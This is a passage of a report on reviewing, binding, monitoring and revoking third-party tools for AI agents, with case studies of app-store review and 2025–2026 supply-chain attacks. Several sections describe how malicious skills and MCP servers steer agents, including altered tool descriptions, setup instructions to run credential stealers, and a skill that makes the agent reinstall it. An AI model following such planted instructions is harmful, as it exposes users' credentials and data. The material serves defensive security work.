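The team also looked for violations among children's voice apps already in the stores. They tested 755 of Alexa's 3,401 children's skills and found 31 with violations. Of these, 18 asked for personal information, nine advertised or sent children elsewhere, and four asked for a five-star rating. Another 34 skills were broken. The violation rate for the whole store can't be estimated from this sample, because the team chose skills that had a privacy policy or a low rating, expecting to find problems there.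 They also tested all 114 of Google's children's actions and found one violation.

The researchers then surveyed 203 users in the United States. About 71% of the Alexa users and 90% of the Google users said they definitely or probably trusted the company to detect inappropriate content. More than 90% of both groups expected the company to reject bad apps before publication. Only about a third of the parents who used Alexa tested children's skills at least half the time before enabling them. Parents who don't test skills rely on the reviewers, who approved every bad children's skill in this experiment.

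Amazon replied that it had added certification checks and appreciated the work. Google said it would keep improving its processes. It also removed the offending children's action, fixed a flaw in its back end and paid the researchers a reward.

The experiment mostly tested content rules, so it doesn't show how either company would have handled malware. The apps were also new and had almost no users. *Voice App Developer Experiences with Alexa and Google Assistant* (Seymour, Abdi and colleagues, 2024) reports that some professional developers believe Amazon checks popular skills more strictly. If they are right, the average Alexa user was safer than the 100% figure suggests. But a tiered scheme has to judge newly published tools first, and the result for new skills is about as bad as it could be.

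### Why certification was hard

A tester who can't see an app's code can only test it by talking to it. The 2022 paper by Seymour and colleagues gives the example of an app that orders a taxi only after the user has supplied an address. Testing each function separately will never reach the order, and there are soon too many possible sequences to check them all.

Developers could replace an Alexa skill's back end after certification without telling anyone. Cheng's team demonstrated this with a children's skill that asked for a first name, which the rules allowed. After Amazon certified it, they changed the question and collected full names from their own test conversations. The change worked because the certified front end already accepted several kinds of information, including surnames and street names. Alexa passes on only the information that a skill's front end can recognise, so a narrower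 front end would have made the new question much less useful. MCP tools have a similar weakness, because a dishonest developer can collect more information through a schema that accepts any text than through one that accepts only a date.

Reviewers and users also knew little about who had published an app. Developers could choose almost any name, and users had no effective way to see a developer's other apps, so a complaint affected one app at a time. Seymour and colleagues describe a skill called "Praise Me" that researchers had reported. More than two years later, it still asked for personal data, and its privacy policy link led to a pornographic site.

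Their main proposal is for the platform to host the code, so that it can detect every change and certify the app again. They also want developers to supply a map of the possible conversations and to publish under a real name or that of a registered company. They admit that certifying every change would slow development. Recertification also wouldn't stop an approved app from fetching forbidden content from elsewhere, although the fixed front end would limit what the app could do with that content.

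### What developers did about it

In the later study, Seymour and colleagues interviewed 30 developers and analysed 27 of the interviews. Many found certification arbitrary. One complained that Amazon had rejected a feature after letting it through about 20 times over two years. Another had a skill rejected in France for one reason and in Mexico for another. A third had built a booking service that could fail certification if nothing was available to book when the tester called.

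Developers avoided review by putting as much as possible into the back end, where changes needed no approval, and some professionals asked contacts inside Amazon to speed up the process. These were ordinary developers with products to maintain. The researchers warn that unpredictable certification also discourages developers from fixing security flaws. A platform that makes every update wait two weeks for an uncertain verdict may get to review fewer changes than one that checks small updates in a day.

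The study recommends consistent training for reviewers and advance notice of rule changes. It also recommends that if a reviewer finds an old problem during an update, the platform should let the update go ahead and give the developer time to fix the problem. That is sensible for a missing disclaimer, but a platform should not wait if the old problem is password theft.

Many violations were probably honest mistakes. *SkillScanner* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 34 Alexa developers, 33 of whom said they were at least somewhat aware of Amazon's rules. When the researchers showed them sample skills, 21 noticed that asking for a child's birthday broke the rules, but only one noticed that offering to predict a baby's gender did too. The team then ran its scanner on 2,451 open-source skills and found 1,328 violations in 786 of them. About a third of the violations came from copied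 code. The sources included 42 examples that appeared to be Amazon's own, and developers had copied faults from these into other skills 81 times.

Companies that publish sample MCP servers or starter skills should put them through the same checks as third-party tools, because correcting 42 examples is much easier than catching 81 copies in review.

### Whether review reduces the number of bad apps

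App-store review may still do some good. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) used records from 12 million Android devices, covering June to September 2019, to find out where unwanted apps came from. It counted an app as unwanted if at least four antivirus products flagged it, so the category includes apps with aggressive advertising as well as malware.

| Source of the app | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Share of the source's apps that were unwanted |
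|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Web browser | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 3.8% |

Apps from other stores were about five times as likely to be unwanted as those from Google Play. But Google Play delivered two-thirds of all unwanted installs because people used it so much. Over the four months, 18.3% of the devices encountered at least one unwanted app.

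The fivefold difference doesn't measure the effect of review alone. People who install apps from elsewhere may already be looking for riskier ones. Rates also differed widely among the other stores, with Amazon's at 0.7% and Huawei's at 11.7%. This suggests that how a store is run matters, although the two served different customers. Antivirus products sometimes flag harmless apps that use tools to disguise their code, and if such tools are more common in some stores, the gap will look bigger than it is. All the devices belonged to customers of one security company.

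Together, these findings are fairly good evidence that a well-run store contains fewer bad apps. This fits with the voice-app experiment, where Google's stricter review of children's voice apps stopped three-quarters of the bad ones, while its general review stopped about half.

Review also creates some accountability, since a store that knows its developers can close their accounts. But Kotzias and colleagues found one company distributing its apps through at least six Google Play accounts, so that losing one would not affect the rest. They also describe malware in CamScanner, a popular scanning app on Google Play. CamScanner's developers blamed an advertising component from another company. In a case like that, closing the developer's account would punish the wrong party and wouldn't protect other apps that include the component.

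### Browser extensions that kept their badges

In December 2025, Koi, which later audited ClawHub, described the most awkward case for certification, a group it calls ShadyPanda. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users*, five browser extensions with 300,000 users behaved normally from 2018 until mid-2024, when an update made them download new code every hour and run it in the browser. They recorded users' browsing histories and sent them out.

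Google had at one point featured and verified Clean Master, one of the five extensions, according to The Hacker News (2025). Clean Master had more than 200,000 installs, according to Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025), so it accounted for most of the affected users. Koi argues that Google's badges helped the group gain users, which seems likely, but nobody has measured how many people installed the extension because of them.

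The headline figure of 4.3 million users covers the whole campaign, and about four million of them had extensions other than the five. Koi found that these other extensions were still recording every page visited and every search on 1 December, and sending the data to servers in China, according to Information Age's *Four million browsers infected with spyware*.

The group knew that nobody was watching what happened after its updates, according to Security Boulevard. Even a reviewer who examined the 2024 update would have seen only the instruction to download code, not the code that arrived later. Red Hot Cyber's *ShadyPanda Malware Infects 4.3M Browsers with Chrome Edge Extensions* (2025) reports that the malicious code was also disguised and became inactive when anyone opened the browser's developer tools. After Koi's report, Google confirmed that the extensions were no longer in its store.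 Microsoft told SecurityWeek that nobody had notified it and that it had removed the extensions from its own store.

A trial period would not have exposed these extensions, since few platforms would wait more than five years before promoting a tool. The badge made matters worse because users could reasonably assume it covered the version they were running. A store could reduce the problem by limiting each badge to the version the store examined and by refusing badges to anything that downloads and runs new code.

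### Which lessons carry over to AI tools

App stores' identity checks carry over well to AI tool marketplaces. ClawHub let any week-old GitHub account publish, which was even looser than the voice stores' rules on names. Google now lets students and hobbyists skip full verification for Android if they distribute their apps to a limited number of devices. An AI tool marketplace could do the same at its lowest tier, so that an unknown developer's tool starts with few users as well as few permissions.

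Platforms could also copy the method of Cheng and colleagues and test their own reviewers. Outsiders would submit harmless imitations of bad tools without warning, and the platform would withdraw any that passed review before anyone could use them. If reviewers caught 59 in a row, the platform could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5% of tools like those. Customers would learn more from that result than from a count of rejections. The imitations would need to vary, because reviewers who catch every fake weather tool may still miss a fake calendar.

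Platform hosting works for only some AI tools. A marketplace can host a small currency converter, but a bank's connector to its own accounts has to run on the bank's servers. Reviewers can't inspect the code on such outside servers, just as Alexa's reviewers couldn't, so the user has to trust the company that runs the server.

The biggest difference between phone apps and many AI tools is that phone apps are more confined. A phone's operating system keeps apps apart and requires the user's permission before they can use the camera or contacts. If a malicious calculator app gets past Apple's reviewers, it still can't open the banking app's files. Voice apps could do even less, because they ran no code on the user's device. Many AI tools run with the user's permissions, so a reviewer's mistake can expose every file and account the user can access.

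Suppose 0.3% of the tools in a marketplace are malicious, close to the background rate in recent surveys, and each of a company's 1,000 employees installs 20 at random. About 58 employees would have at least one malicious tool. If review cut the rate to a fifth of that, the number would fall to about 12. That large improvement might be enough on phones, but if a malicious AI tool can read everything its user can, the company still has a serious breach. Even with review on the scale of an app store's, it would therefore be unsafe to give AI tools the same freedom as apps without sandboxing them too.

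User reports will probably work less well too. When a voice app says something offensive, the user hears it, and about 70% of those surveyed said they would leave a bad review. But when a tool copies a password file while fetching the weather, the user sees nothing wrong, so platforms will have to rely more on logs and less on complaints.

Badges matter less when the assistant chooses the tool. About 42% of the Alexa users in the survey enabled skills by voice, without seeing the store page. When several skills had the same name, Alexa generally opened the one with the most reviews, even if another had a better rating. Users are in the same position when an AI agent picks tools from a list. The client therefore has to enforce the tier, for example by hiding unreviewed tools from the model when it handles confidential files.

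Finally, many AI tools never go through a store. On Android, Google Play accounted for 87% of installs in the 2019 data, so its review covered most of what people installed. Agent users, however, can copy a skill from a colleague or connect to a server by pasting in its address. A client should treat any tool added this way as new and start it in the sandbox, even if the same developer has an approved tool in the directory.

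## Binding approval to the software that runs

Before running an approved tool, the client has to check that it is the same software the reviewers examined. Checking the name isn't enough, because a name can pass to a different owner. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes how npm, a public registry for JavaScript packages, recognised developers' code repositories by name instead of by permanent ID. Bloom Security, which reported the flaw, counted more than 1,500 exposed packages with over 10 million downloads in total. GitHub fixed the flaw on 2 October 2026, almost four months after the report.

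The check also has to be automatic. Bloom found that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer, far more than anyone would inspect by hand.

### From source code to a running tool

Suppose the developer of the expenses tool releases version 2.1 and saves its source code in a repository. The repository gives that snapshot a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Changing one comma produces a different hash, and finding different contents with the same hash is practically impossible, so the hash identifies one exact version.

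A build service fetches the snapshot and turns it into a package. The tool relies on other people's components, including one that reads PDF receipts. If the developer asked for "version 4 or later" of the PDF reader, the build would include whichever version was newest that day. A lockfile prevents this by listing the exact version of every component, usually with its hash. The service also produces a component list, often called a software bill of materials (SBOM), which the platform can search if one later turns out to be dangerous.

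The build service then signs a provenance attestation, which is a statement that the package with this hash came from that snapshot through this build process. The signature shows that someone with the service's secret key signed this exact statement.

The platform downloads the package, checks the attestation, tests the tool and records the package's hash in its approval. When a user installs the tool, the client computes the hash of the file it received and does not run the file if that hash differs from the one in the approval. If the developer releases version 2.2 two weeks later, users stay on 2.1 until the platform has examined the new version.

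| Link in the chain | What could go wrong | What fixes the link | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Someone edits the code after review | Hash of the snapshot | Whether the review was any good |
| Components | A newer version slips in | Lockfile | Whether the listed version is safe |
| Build | The package contains different code from the source | Provenance attestation | Whether the source was honest |
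| Download | Someone swaps the file | Signature and package hash | Whether someone stole the signing key |
| Start-up | The client runs an unapproved version | Approved hash | Anything the tool fetches while running |

The hash of the tool's own package doesn't cover components that the computer downloads during installation, so the approval needs their hashes too. A lockfile can record those hashes, but it can also lock in malware if a developer updates to a compromised version.

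### What the SLSA levels require

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that grades how well developers protect this chain. The current version, 1.2, came out in November 2025 and has two tracks, *Build* and *Source*. The levels below come from both.

| Level | What it requires | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Build L1 | Provenance that describes the build, possibly incomplete or unsigned | Catches mistakes, but is trivial to forge |
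| Build L2 | A hosted build service that generates and signs the provenance | Stops changes to the package after the build |
| Build L3 | A service that also keeps builds from influencing each other and keeps signing keys away from the build's own steps | Makes tampering during the build too hard for most attackers |
| Source L1 | A version control system | Identifies each snapshot of the code |
| Source L2 | A complete, permanent history, with signed evidence of who made each change | Makes changes traceable |
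| Source L3 | Continuous enforcement of the organisation's own technical rules, such as mandatory tests | Lets outsiders verify that the rules applied |
| Source L4 | Agreement by two trusted people to every change on protected branches | Makes it harder for one person to insert malicious code |

A tool has a separate level on each track, so it can be Build L3 and Source L1. Further tracks for dependencies and the build environment are still in development (SLSA, 2025).

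No level guarantees that the code is secure or that its developer is honest. The organisation chooses its own trusted people, so a criminal group with two members could meet Source L4. Each level also applies to only one package, so an expenses tool at Build L3 can contain a PDF reader at L0. A platform operator concerned about this has to check each component separately.

Source L4 is also difficult to prove in practice, because the specification calls for repositories to publish a signed summary of their level, but its list of permitted values stops at L3. A platform that wants proof of two-person review should therefore ask for evidence of the review itself.

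### Grading the build or the behaviour

SLSA grades how a tool was made, while Metere's levels for skills (unverified, declared, tested and formal) grade what is known about its behaviour. A tool can therefore rank high on one scale and low on the other. For example, an attacker could publish the source of a weather tool that steals passwords and build it on an L3 service, while a harmless unit converter built on a developer's laptop could get L0.

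A platform needs both a behaviour grade and a provenance grade because behaviour tests apply only to the version that testers ran. Provenance lets the platform connect that version to the source code that reviewers read. The platform should keep the two grades separate instead of combining them into one trust score.

Platforms can spare small developers much of the work by running the builds themselves. SLSA recommends trusting a few well-protected build services and checking their output automatically. A marketplace that rebuilt every open-source tool on one L3 service would give the retired engineer's converter the same build grade as a large company's product, though the marketplace would still have to decide whether the converter was safe.

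### Four compromises with valid provenance

In 2026, attackers repeatedly published malware through developers' own release systems, so the packages carried genuine provenance. In May, they published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that the attackers tampered with stored files that the official release process later reused, then stole the temporary credential that identified that process.

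Several reports said these packages had reached Build L3. The SLSA project replies that npm's built-in provenance reaches only L2, and that an L3 service would have kept the contaminated files out of the release. Although the project is defending its own standard, its argument is sound for this attack but weaker for the next three.

On 1 June, attackers compromised packages belonging to the software company Red Hat. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) says someone used a compromised GitHub account to add unauthorised code to the company's repositories. Tech Times' *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised, 57 More Follow* (2026) counts 32 affected packages, all with valid provenance. Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave* (2026) quotes the security company Wiz as saying that the attackers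 bypassed code review.

Red Hat removed the malicious versions and said, as of 3 June, that its customers needed to do nothing. The affected packages were parts of a web console, and the company had released no new version of the console during the attack. But Tech Times advised developers who had installed the packages directly to treat every credential on the machine as stolen.

In August 2026, an outsider published ten malicious versions of a package that generates code for web applications. Sharma (2026) found in *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow* that the project's release system accepted a publishing request without checking who made it, then built the outsider's unreviewed code. According to Corgea's *7nohe openapi react query codegen trinitite supply chain attack august 2026* (2026), the maintainer confirmed this cause, removed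 that publishing route, and revoked the publishing credentials.

Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that all ten versions had valid provenance. A much cruder check of file size would have raised the alarm, because one release was 136 times the size of the version before it (5.7 megabytes, up from 42 kilobytes).

The September case, known as GHAPPIER, involved an MCP server. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports findings by the security company CloudSEK that an attacker used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes on 9 September and changed the release process so that it could publish unattended. The first malicious version failed to install, but the second worked and was the latest version for about 36 minutes.

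GHAPPIER's malware ran when a client started the server, not during installation, so a platform that monitored only installation would have missed it. CloudSEK suspects that malware on a developer's machine gave the attacker access, but couldn't confirm this.

### What provenance got right

The attestations in these cases correctly stated that the packages came from the named projects' release systems. But as CloudSEK wrote, "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest."

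Provenance also stops simpler attacks, such as uploading a fake package under a similar name, because the attacker can't produce an attestation from the real project's repository. The attackers in 2026 had to get inside the real release systems, which is harder than registering a convincing name.

Attestation can also make investigations faster. GHAPPIER's attestation is still in a public log and identifies the attacker's exact change to the source. In the TanStack case, investigators could trace the packages to two failed runs of the release process. Without that record, they would first have had to work out whether the attacker had used the build service.

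The defence is convincing, but it applies only if people understand what provenance means. A green badge next to a package looks like a safety rating, so platforms should word it as a fact about origin, such as "built from this repository". They should never promote a tool on provenance alone.

### What would have stopped these attacks

Better isolation between builds would have blocked the TanStack attack. It probably wouldn't have helped Red Hat or the GHAPPIER maintainer, because those attackers changed the source or the release instructions, and even a perfectly isolated service would have built what it received.

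Requiring proof of two-person review would have been more useful there. One stolen account can't supply two people's approval, so a platform that required this proof would have rejected both sets of packages. The check might not have stopped the August attack, because an official release system built code that nobody had accepted into the project. It would have worked only if it covered the code that went into the package, not just the project's main branch.

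However, two-person review would exclude the many small tools that have only one developer. A platform could use one of its own reviewers as the second person for tools that need sensitive permissions.

An independent party can also rebuild the package from the same source and compare the results. If the build service had added something, the two packages would differ. This works only when the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always gives an identical package. The comparison also can't detect malicious source code, because both packages would include it.

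The simplest measure is to delay new releases. The August versions were available for about three hours, according to Wiz's *7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen compromised in supply chain attack* (2026). OSV's *MAL-2026-15494* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, appeared about three hours after the first of these versions. A platform that held every new release for 24 hours would have avoided them and GHAPPIER's versions.

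Waiting delays urgent security fixes, so the platform needs a faster route for those, with a person checking the change. It also relies on someone else finding the malware first. No public advisory had appeared eleven days after the GHAPPIER attack, and a patient group like ShadyPanda would outlast the delay.

Users who kept an older version in their lockfile avoided all of this, as long as they didn't update during the attack. After npm removed the August versions, projects locked to one of them failed with a "not found" error, which is inconvenient but much better than installing the malware again.

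### Why AI tools are harder to pin down

A tool's description can steer the agent, so the approval has to cover everything the model reads. The expenses tool's description could change from "adds up receipts" to "adds up receipts; first open the password file" without any change to the tool's code or package hash.

The client can hash each tool's name, description, schema and labels as the server sends them, then compare the result with the hash of the approved version. It should first put the fields in a fixed order so that reordering alone doesn't change the hash. The client should repeat this comparison whenever the server sends a new list. It also catches a server that shows reviewers one description and users another.

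Linked content is harder to bind to an approval, because a skill's hash covers the address of a linked page but not the page itself. A skill that tells the agent to follow instructions on a web page has this problem, as do the 705 ClawHub skills that told agents to download and run a script. The safest solution is to copy the page or script into the skill, where reviewers can see it and the hash covers it. If the content has to stay online, the platform can record its hash and block it if it changes. Neither solution works for content that should change, such as today's exchange rates, so the agent has to treat such content as data rather than instructions.

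A remote server gives the client no code to hash. The client can confirm only that it has reached the right web address and that the tool descriptions haven't changed. The Brown researchers suggest hardware-backed proof, which would help, but only if the developer adopts it.

Since a skill's effect also depends on the model that follows it, the approval should name the model versions that testers used.

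### A signed admission document for MCP servers

Two recent proposals try to tie approval more firmly to AI tools. One, *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026), adds a check that runs before an agent may use an MCP server, without changing the protocol's messages.

The server publishes a short signed document at a standard web address. The document gives the server's identity, publisher, version and clearance, which is the most sensitive kind of data the server may handle. A hospital might use levels such as public, internal and patient data. The client then makes these checks in order and refuses the connection at the first failure:

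1. The document is readable and describes an MCP server.
2. It has a signature and names the key that made it.
3. The key is on the operator's list of trusted keys.
4. The key hasn't expired.
5. The operator allows this key to vouch for the claimed clearance.
6. The signature matches the document.
7. The clearance is high enough for the data involved.
8. If the document lists permitted web addresses, the server is at one of them.

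The fifth check prevents developers from signing the approval that gives their own tools access to patient data. The operator's list of keys locks when the client starts, so a compromised agent can't add a key later.

Admitting a server doesn't give the agent access to all its tools. The operator also keeps a list of permitted tools, and the client blocks calls to any other tool before they reach the server. For Gmail, the list might allow searching messages and creating drafts but not deleting messages. If the server later adds a tool called "delete everything", the agent can't use it. The client records each decision in a log where later edits can be detected.

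The strict version of Metere's software enforces all this. The open version reports a failed server check as a warning and lets the client decide whether to continue.

### How much the admission tests prove

Metere had a small language model write 27,025 different tool names meant to get past the list, using tricks such as invisible characters and near-identical spellings. The software blocked all of them and also rejected all 14,378 forged documents.

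These large numbers are less impressive than they look, because the software accepts only names that match the list exactly and the model had no trusted key to sign with. A million more attempts would probably have given the same result. The tests do show that the software follows its own rules, and during development they exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which didn't properly tie documents to web addresses.

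More seriously, the document doesn't contain a hash of the server's code or of its tools' descriptions. It gives a version number, but the developer doesn't have to change that number when the code changes. A permitted tool called "search messages" could start copying messages elsewhere and still pass every check. Metere acknowledges that tools can change after admission and leaves this to separate monitoring. The documents also have no expiry date of their own, and a compromised key can't be withdrawn online.

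Another problem is that public servers don't publish these documents yet, including Google's, which the system was designed to use. For Gmail, the client skips the document and relies on a locally signed configuration file and the list of permitted tools. That list is therefore the most useful part of the proposal today, and any platform could adopt it without waiting for a standard.

The draft standard also needs a correction. Its text tells clients to ignore unfamiliar fields in a document, while its formal schema forbids such fields. Two clients could therefore follow the standard and disagree about whether to admit a server.

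### A certificate for the agent's whole set of tools

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, attaches approval to the agent instead of the server. An issuer gives the agent a certificate, based on the format that websites use, which names its model and contains one hash covering all its tools. To compute it, the issuer lists each tool's ID, version, permissions and individual hash in a standard order, then hashes the whole list:

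H = SHA-256(ordered list of tools).

When the agent asks to use a credential, such as a company's accounting password, a verifier runs four checks:

1. Every certificate in the chain, from a trusted issuer down to this agent, is genuine, and no agent has passed on more authority than it had.
2. The hash of the agent's current tools equals the hash in its certificate.
3. The agent's limits allow it to use this credential.
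4. Nobody has revoked the certificate.

Suppose a company certifies an agent that has tools for writing and testing code, and someone then adds a web browser. The agent's identity and password are unchanged, so an ordinary login would still work. But the hash no longer matches, so the verifier refuses access until a person approves the new set of tools.

The certificate also covers the combination of tools, which grading each tool separately would miss. This gives the issuer a reason to consider how the tools might interact.

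The check is fast, taking 97 microseconds in the basic version and 13.8 milliseconds in a more private version that lets an agent prove what it is allowed to do without revealing all its tools. In tests with chains of 5 to 20 agents, the whole framework added less than 0.02% overhead. It detected seven planted attacks with no false alarms, although Zhou had defined those attacks and designed the system to catch them.

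The certificate is less reliable for closed-source tools because the developer can replace the code without changing the hash. The hash covers the source code of an open-source tool, but only a public summary of a closed-source one, with its name, version and schema. Even a new description might go unnoticed unless it is part of the schema.

The second check also depends on an accurate list of the agent's current tools. A compromised agent could report the old list, so the client should compile the list itself from the files and descriptions it has loaded.

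An agent with 20 tools, each updated once a month, would need a new certificate about every working day, which would soon cause approval fatigue. Grouping routine updates into one weekly review would help, as long as urgent security fixes didn't have to wait.

The table compares how the two proposals handle changes after approval:

| What changes | Metere's admission check | Zhou's certificate |
|---|---|---|
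| A server adds a tool | Blocks the tool | Blocks access once the tool joins the agent's set |
| A local tool's code | Misses it | Detects it if the source is open |
| A tool's description | Misses it | Detects it if the hash includes the description |
| A remote server's code | Misses it | Misses it |
| A linked web page | Misses it | Misses it |

### What an approval should record

Neither proposal is complete, but a platform can combine the useful parts in its own approval record. For the expenses tool, the record would contain hashes of the package, its components, its manifest and the description the model reads. It would also list the source snapshot, the tested model versions and the tier. The platform would sign the record so that clients could verify it without repeating every check. SLSA describes similar signed summaries for provenance.

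Separate hashes also reduce the work of reviewing updates, because they show which part changed. If only the description has changed, the platform can have a model and a person read the new text without repeating every code test. If only the PDF reader has changed, testers can concentrate on PDF receipts. A single hash for everything would show only that something had changed.

A remote server's record can't include a code hash, so its approval should be weaker. The platform can tie the approval to the server's web address, signing key and descriptions, and have it expire after, for example, 30 days. An expiry date won't reveal a change made on the second day, so limits on the data the tool receives still matter.

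## Monitoring, demoting and revoking approved tools

Reviewers approve a tool as it is when they examine it, but many tools soon change. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) studied the 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry that had published more than one version by August 2026. About 51% had changed their description, packages or web address between versions. More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host while keeping the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

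*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) got a lower figure by following every server in the registry, including those that never release a second version. It found that 11.9% of the records changed within 30 days. The two results are compatible because Kraishan's servers had all released an update and had up to eleven months to do it.

Both figures leave out the descriptions the model reads, because the registry doesn't store them. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the tools themselves and found that 32.5% of servers' original tools had changed by the latest version and another 22.1% were gone.

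### What should reopen an approval

| Event | How the platform notices | What users get until someone has checked |
|---|---|---|
| New code | The package hash changes | The approved version |
| Changed tool description | The client compares it with the approved text | The approved version, or no risky actions if the tool is remote |
| New permission | The manifest differs from the approved one | The old permissions |
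| New owner | The account, signing key or web domain changes hands | The approved version, with updates switched off |
| Changed dependency | The lockfile differs, or a public database lists a component as malicious | The approved version, or nothing if it contains the malicious component |
| Unexpected behaviour | The sandbox logs an undeclared file, address or program | A lower tier or a freeze, depending on severity |

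A change in a tool's ownership is easy to miss because the software may stay the same for months after a sale. Platforms should require developers to report transfers and treat an unreported transfer as a reason to freeze the tool.

Remote servers are hard to handle because the client has no old version to fall back on. Under the procedure Microsoft describes for the MCP servers its own staff use, the client pauses high-risk actions if a tool's description no longer matches the approved one, and resumes them once reviewers approve the change. Microsoft presents parts of this system as goals, so not all of it is in operation.

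Rechecking everything after every small edit would overwhelm reviewers. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al., 2026) suggests asking for new approval only when a change passes a set threshold. The threshold has to be based on what the change does rather than its size, because one added line can be enough to steal every email a user sends.

Kraishan found that servers with silent changes, in which the name stayed the same while the description or destination changed, had about three times the odds of a serious weakness. But past changes are a poor guide to which servers will change next. Bharti calculated that rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would catch only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed next. Few servers had any history of changing their description, and about half of the changes came from servers that had just joined the registry.

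Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and regularly sweeping the whole catalogue. In July 2026 the registry had about 39 description changes a day. At ten minutes each, rechecking them would take six and a half hours, roughly one reviewer's day. This estimate covers only the registry's own description, which is limited to 100 characters, so checking the full tool descriptions would take longer.

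### Three tools that people trusted too long

In September 2025 a developer copied the official MCP server of Postmark, an email-sending service, from GitHub and published the copy on npm as "postmark-mcp". Koi found that the first 15 versions were clean and that the next one had an extra line, which sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September and the harmful version to 17 September. By those dates, the developer built a record of 15 clean versions in only two days. Promotion should therefore depend on time and independent use, not on the number of releases.

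The public malware record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared on 26 September, nine days after the harmful version. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were sending the developer 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but this is a guess that assumes a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. Paubox, an email security company, reports 1,643 downloads in total. Nobody has published a count of actual victims.

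The second case lasted longer. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, an attacker cloned the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, on 2 July 2026. The marketplace skills.sh showed the first installs on 5 July, when the skills were still clean. On 11 July the attacker changed the skills' setup instructions so that agents would download and run a credential-stealing program. Zenity Labs noticed the attack late on 1 August. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing about them.

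By then skills.sh displayed more than 1.7 million installs. That figure combines several related skills, counts repeat installs and includes the clean period, so the number of people affected is unknown. The same attacker published two packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software, and outside researchers caught one within an hour and the other in under two. The gap between two hours and three weeks suggests that far fewer people were watching the skills marketplace, though this is evidence from only one attacker.

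In June 2026 the security firm AIR showed that a skill could pass every scanner it tried while relying on outside content that could change later. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, but The Hacker News (2026) points out that nobody has confirmed this figure and that AIR was launching its own skill marketplace. Li and colleagues report that AIR also scanned 142,836 published skills and found 17,822 (12%) that depend on outside instructions that aren't guaranteed to stay the same.

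### From alarm to readmission

Once an approved tool looks harmful, the platform has to take several steps in quick succession, and it should decide beforehand who may take each one.

| Step | What happens | Who may act |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A log, scanner, user or outside researcher raises an alarm | Anyone |
| Freeze or demote | Clients stop the tool or block its risky actions | An automatic rule, any reviewer, or an organisation's administrator for its own users |
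| Notify | Users and the developer learn what happened and what to do | The platform's security team |
| Remove | Clients delete installed copies and refuse to start any that remain | The platform, or the user where the client can't do it |
| Rotate credentials | Owners cancel and replace every key the tool could have read | The owner of each credential |
| Investigate | Staff find the cause, the first harmful version and the data that left | Security staff who didn't approve the tool |
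| Readmit | A corrected version goes through the tests again | A platform reviewer, then each organisation for its own users |

Freezing comes early because the platform can undo it within minutes. A freeze needn't stop everything. For example, Microsoft can block a server's destructive actions while still allowing it to read. It also has off switches in both the client and the gateway that calls pass through. If the alarm concerns data theft, the tool should stop completely because reading is the dangerous part.

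Removal is the weakest step today. The developer of postmark-mcp deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted them, but this did not remove the copies already on users' machines. Skills have the same problem. Li and colleagues note that a skill is a folder the user has copied, and the format has no way to withdraw it. TechRadar warned that users still had to delete the skills by hand after the Paperclip takedown.

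Removed tools also come back under other names. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* found that bad actors republish the same skill under new IDs and authors. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign whose original account was gone by late November. AIR still counted 487 public repositories containing the files. Of these, 413 were forks, which are GitHub users' copies of a whole project.

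A platform can do better if it controls the client. Before starting any tool, the client could check a signed list of revoked hashes, and refuse to start tools with sensitive permissions if its list is more than a day old. This would block exact copies under any name, but an attacker could change one character to get a new hash. Deleting the tool's folder may not be enough to remove it. Zenity (2026) found a skill that told the agent to save a standing instruction to reinstall the skill if anyone deleted it, so removal has to cover the agent's saved instructions too. A remote tool has no folder to delete, so the platform can only block its address and cancel its access.

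Users should cancel stolen keys at once but create replacements only after removing the tool, which could otherwise steal the new keys too. More keys may have been stolen than users first realize. Postmark told users of the fake package to consider changing any credentials they had sent by email, because the tool had copied those emails.

Investigators can't rely on the agent's own log. In February 2026 the security company Mitiga published a test skill that copied a developer's entire project to an outside server. Li and colleagues report that the audit log was empty afterwards. Network records from outside the sandbox would have shown the transfer.

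### How a developer appeals

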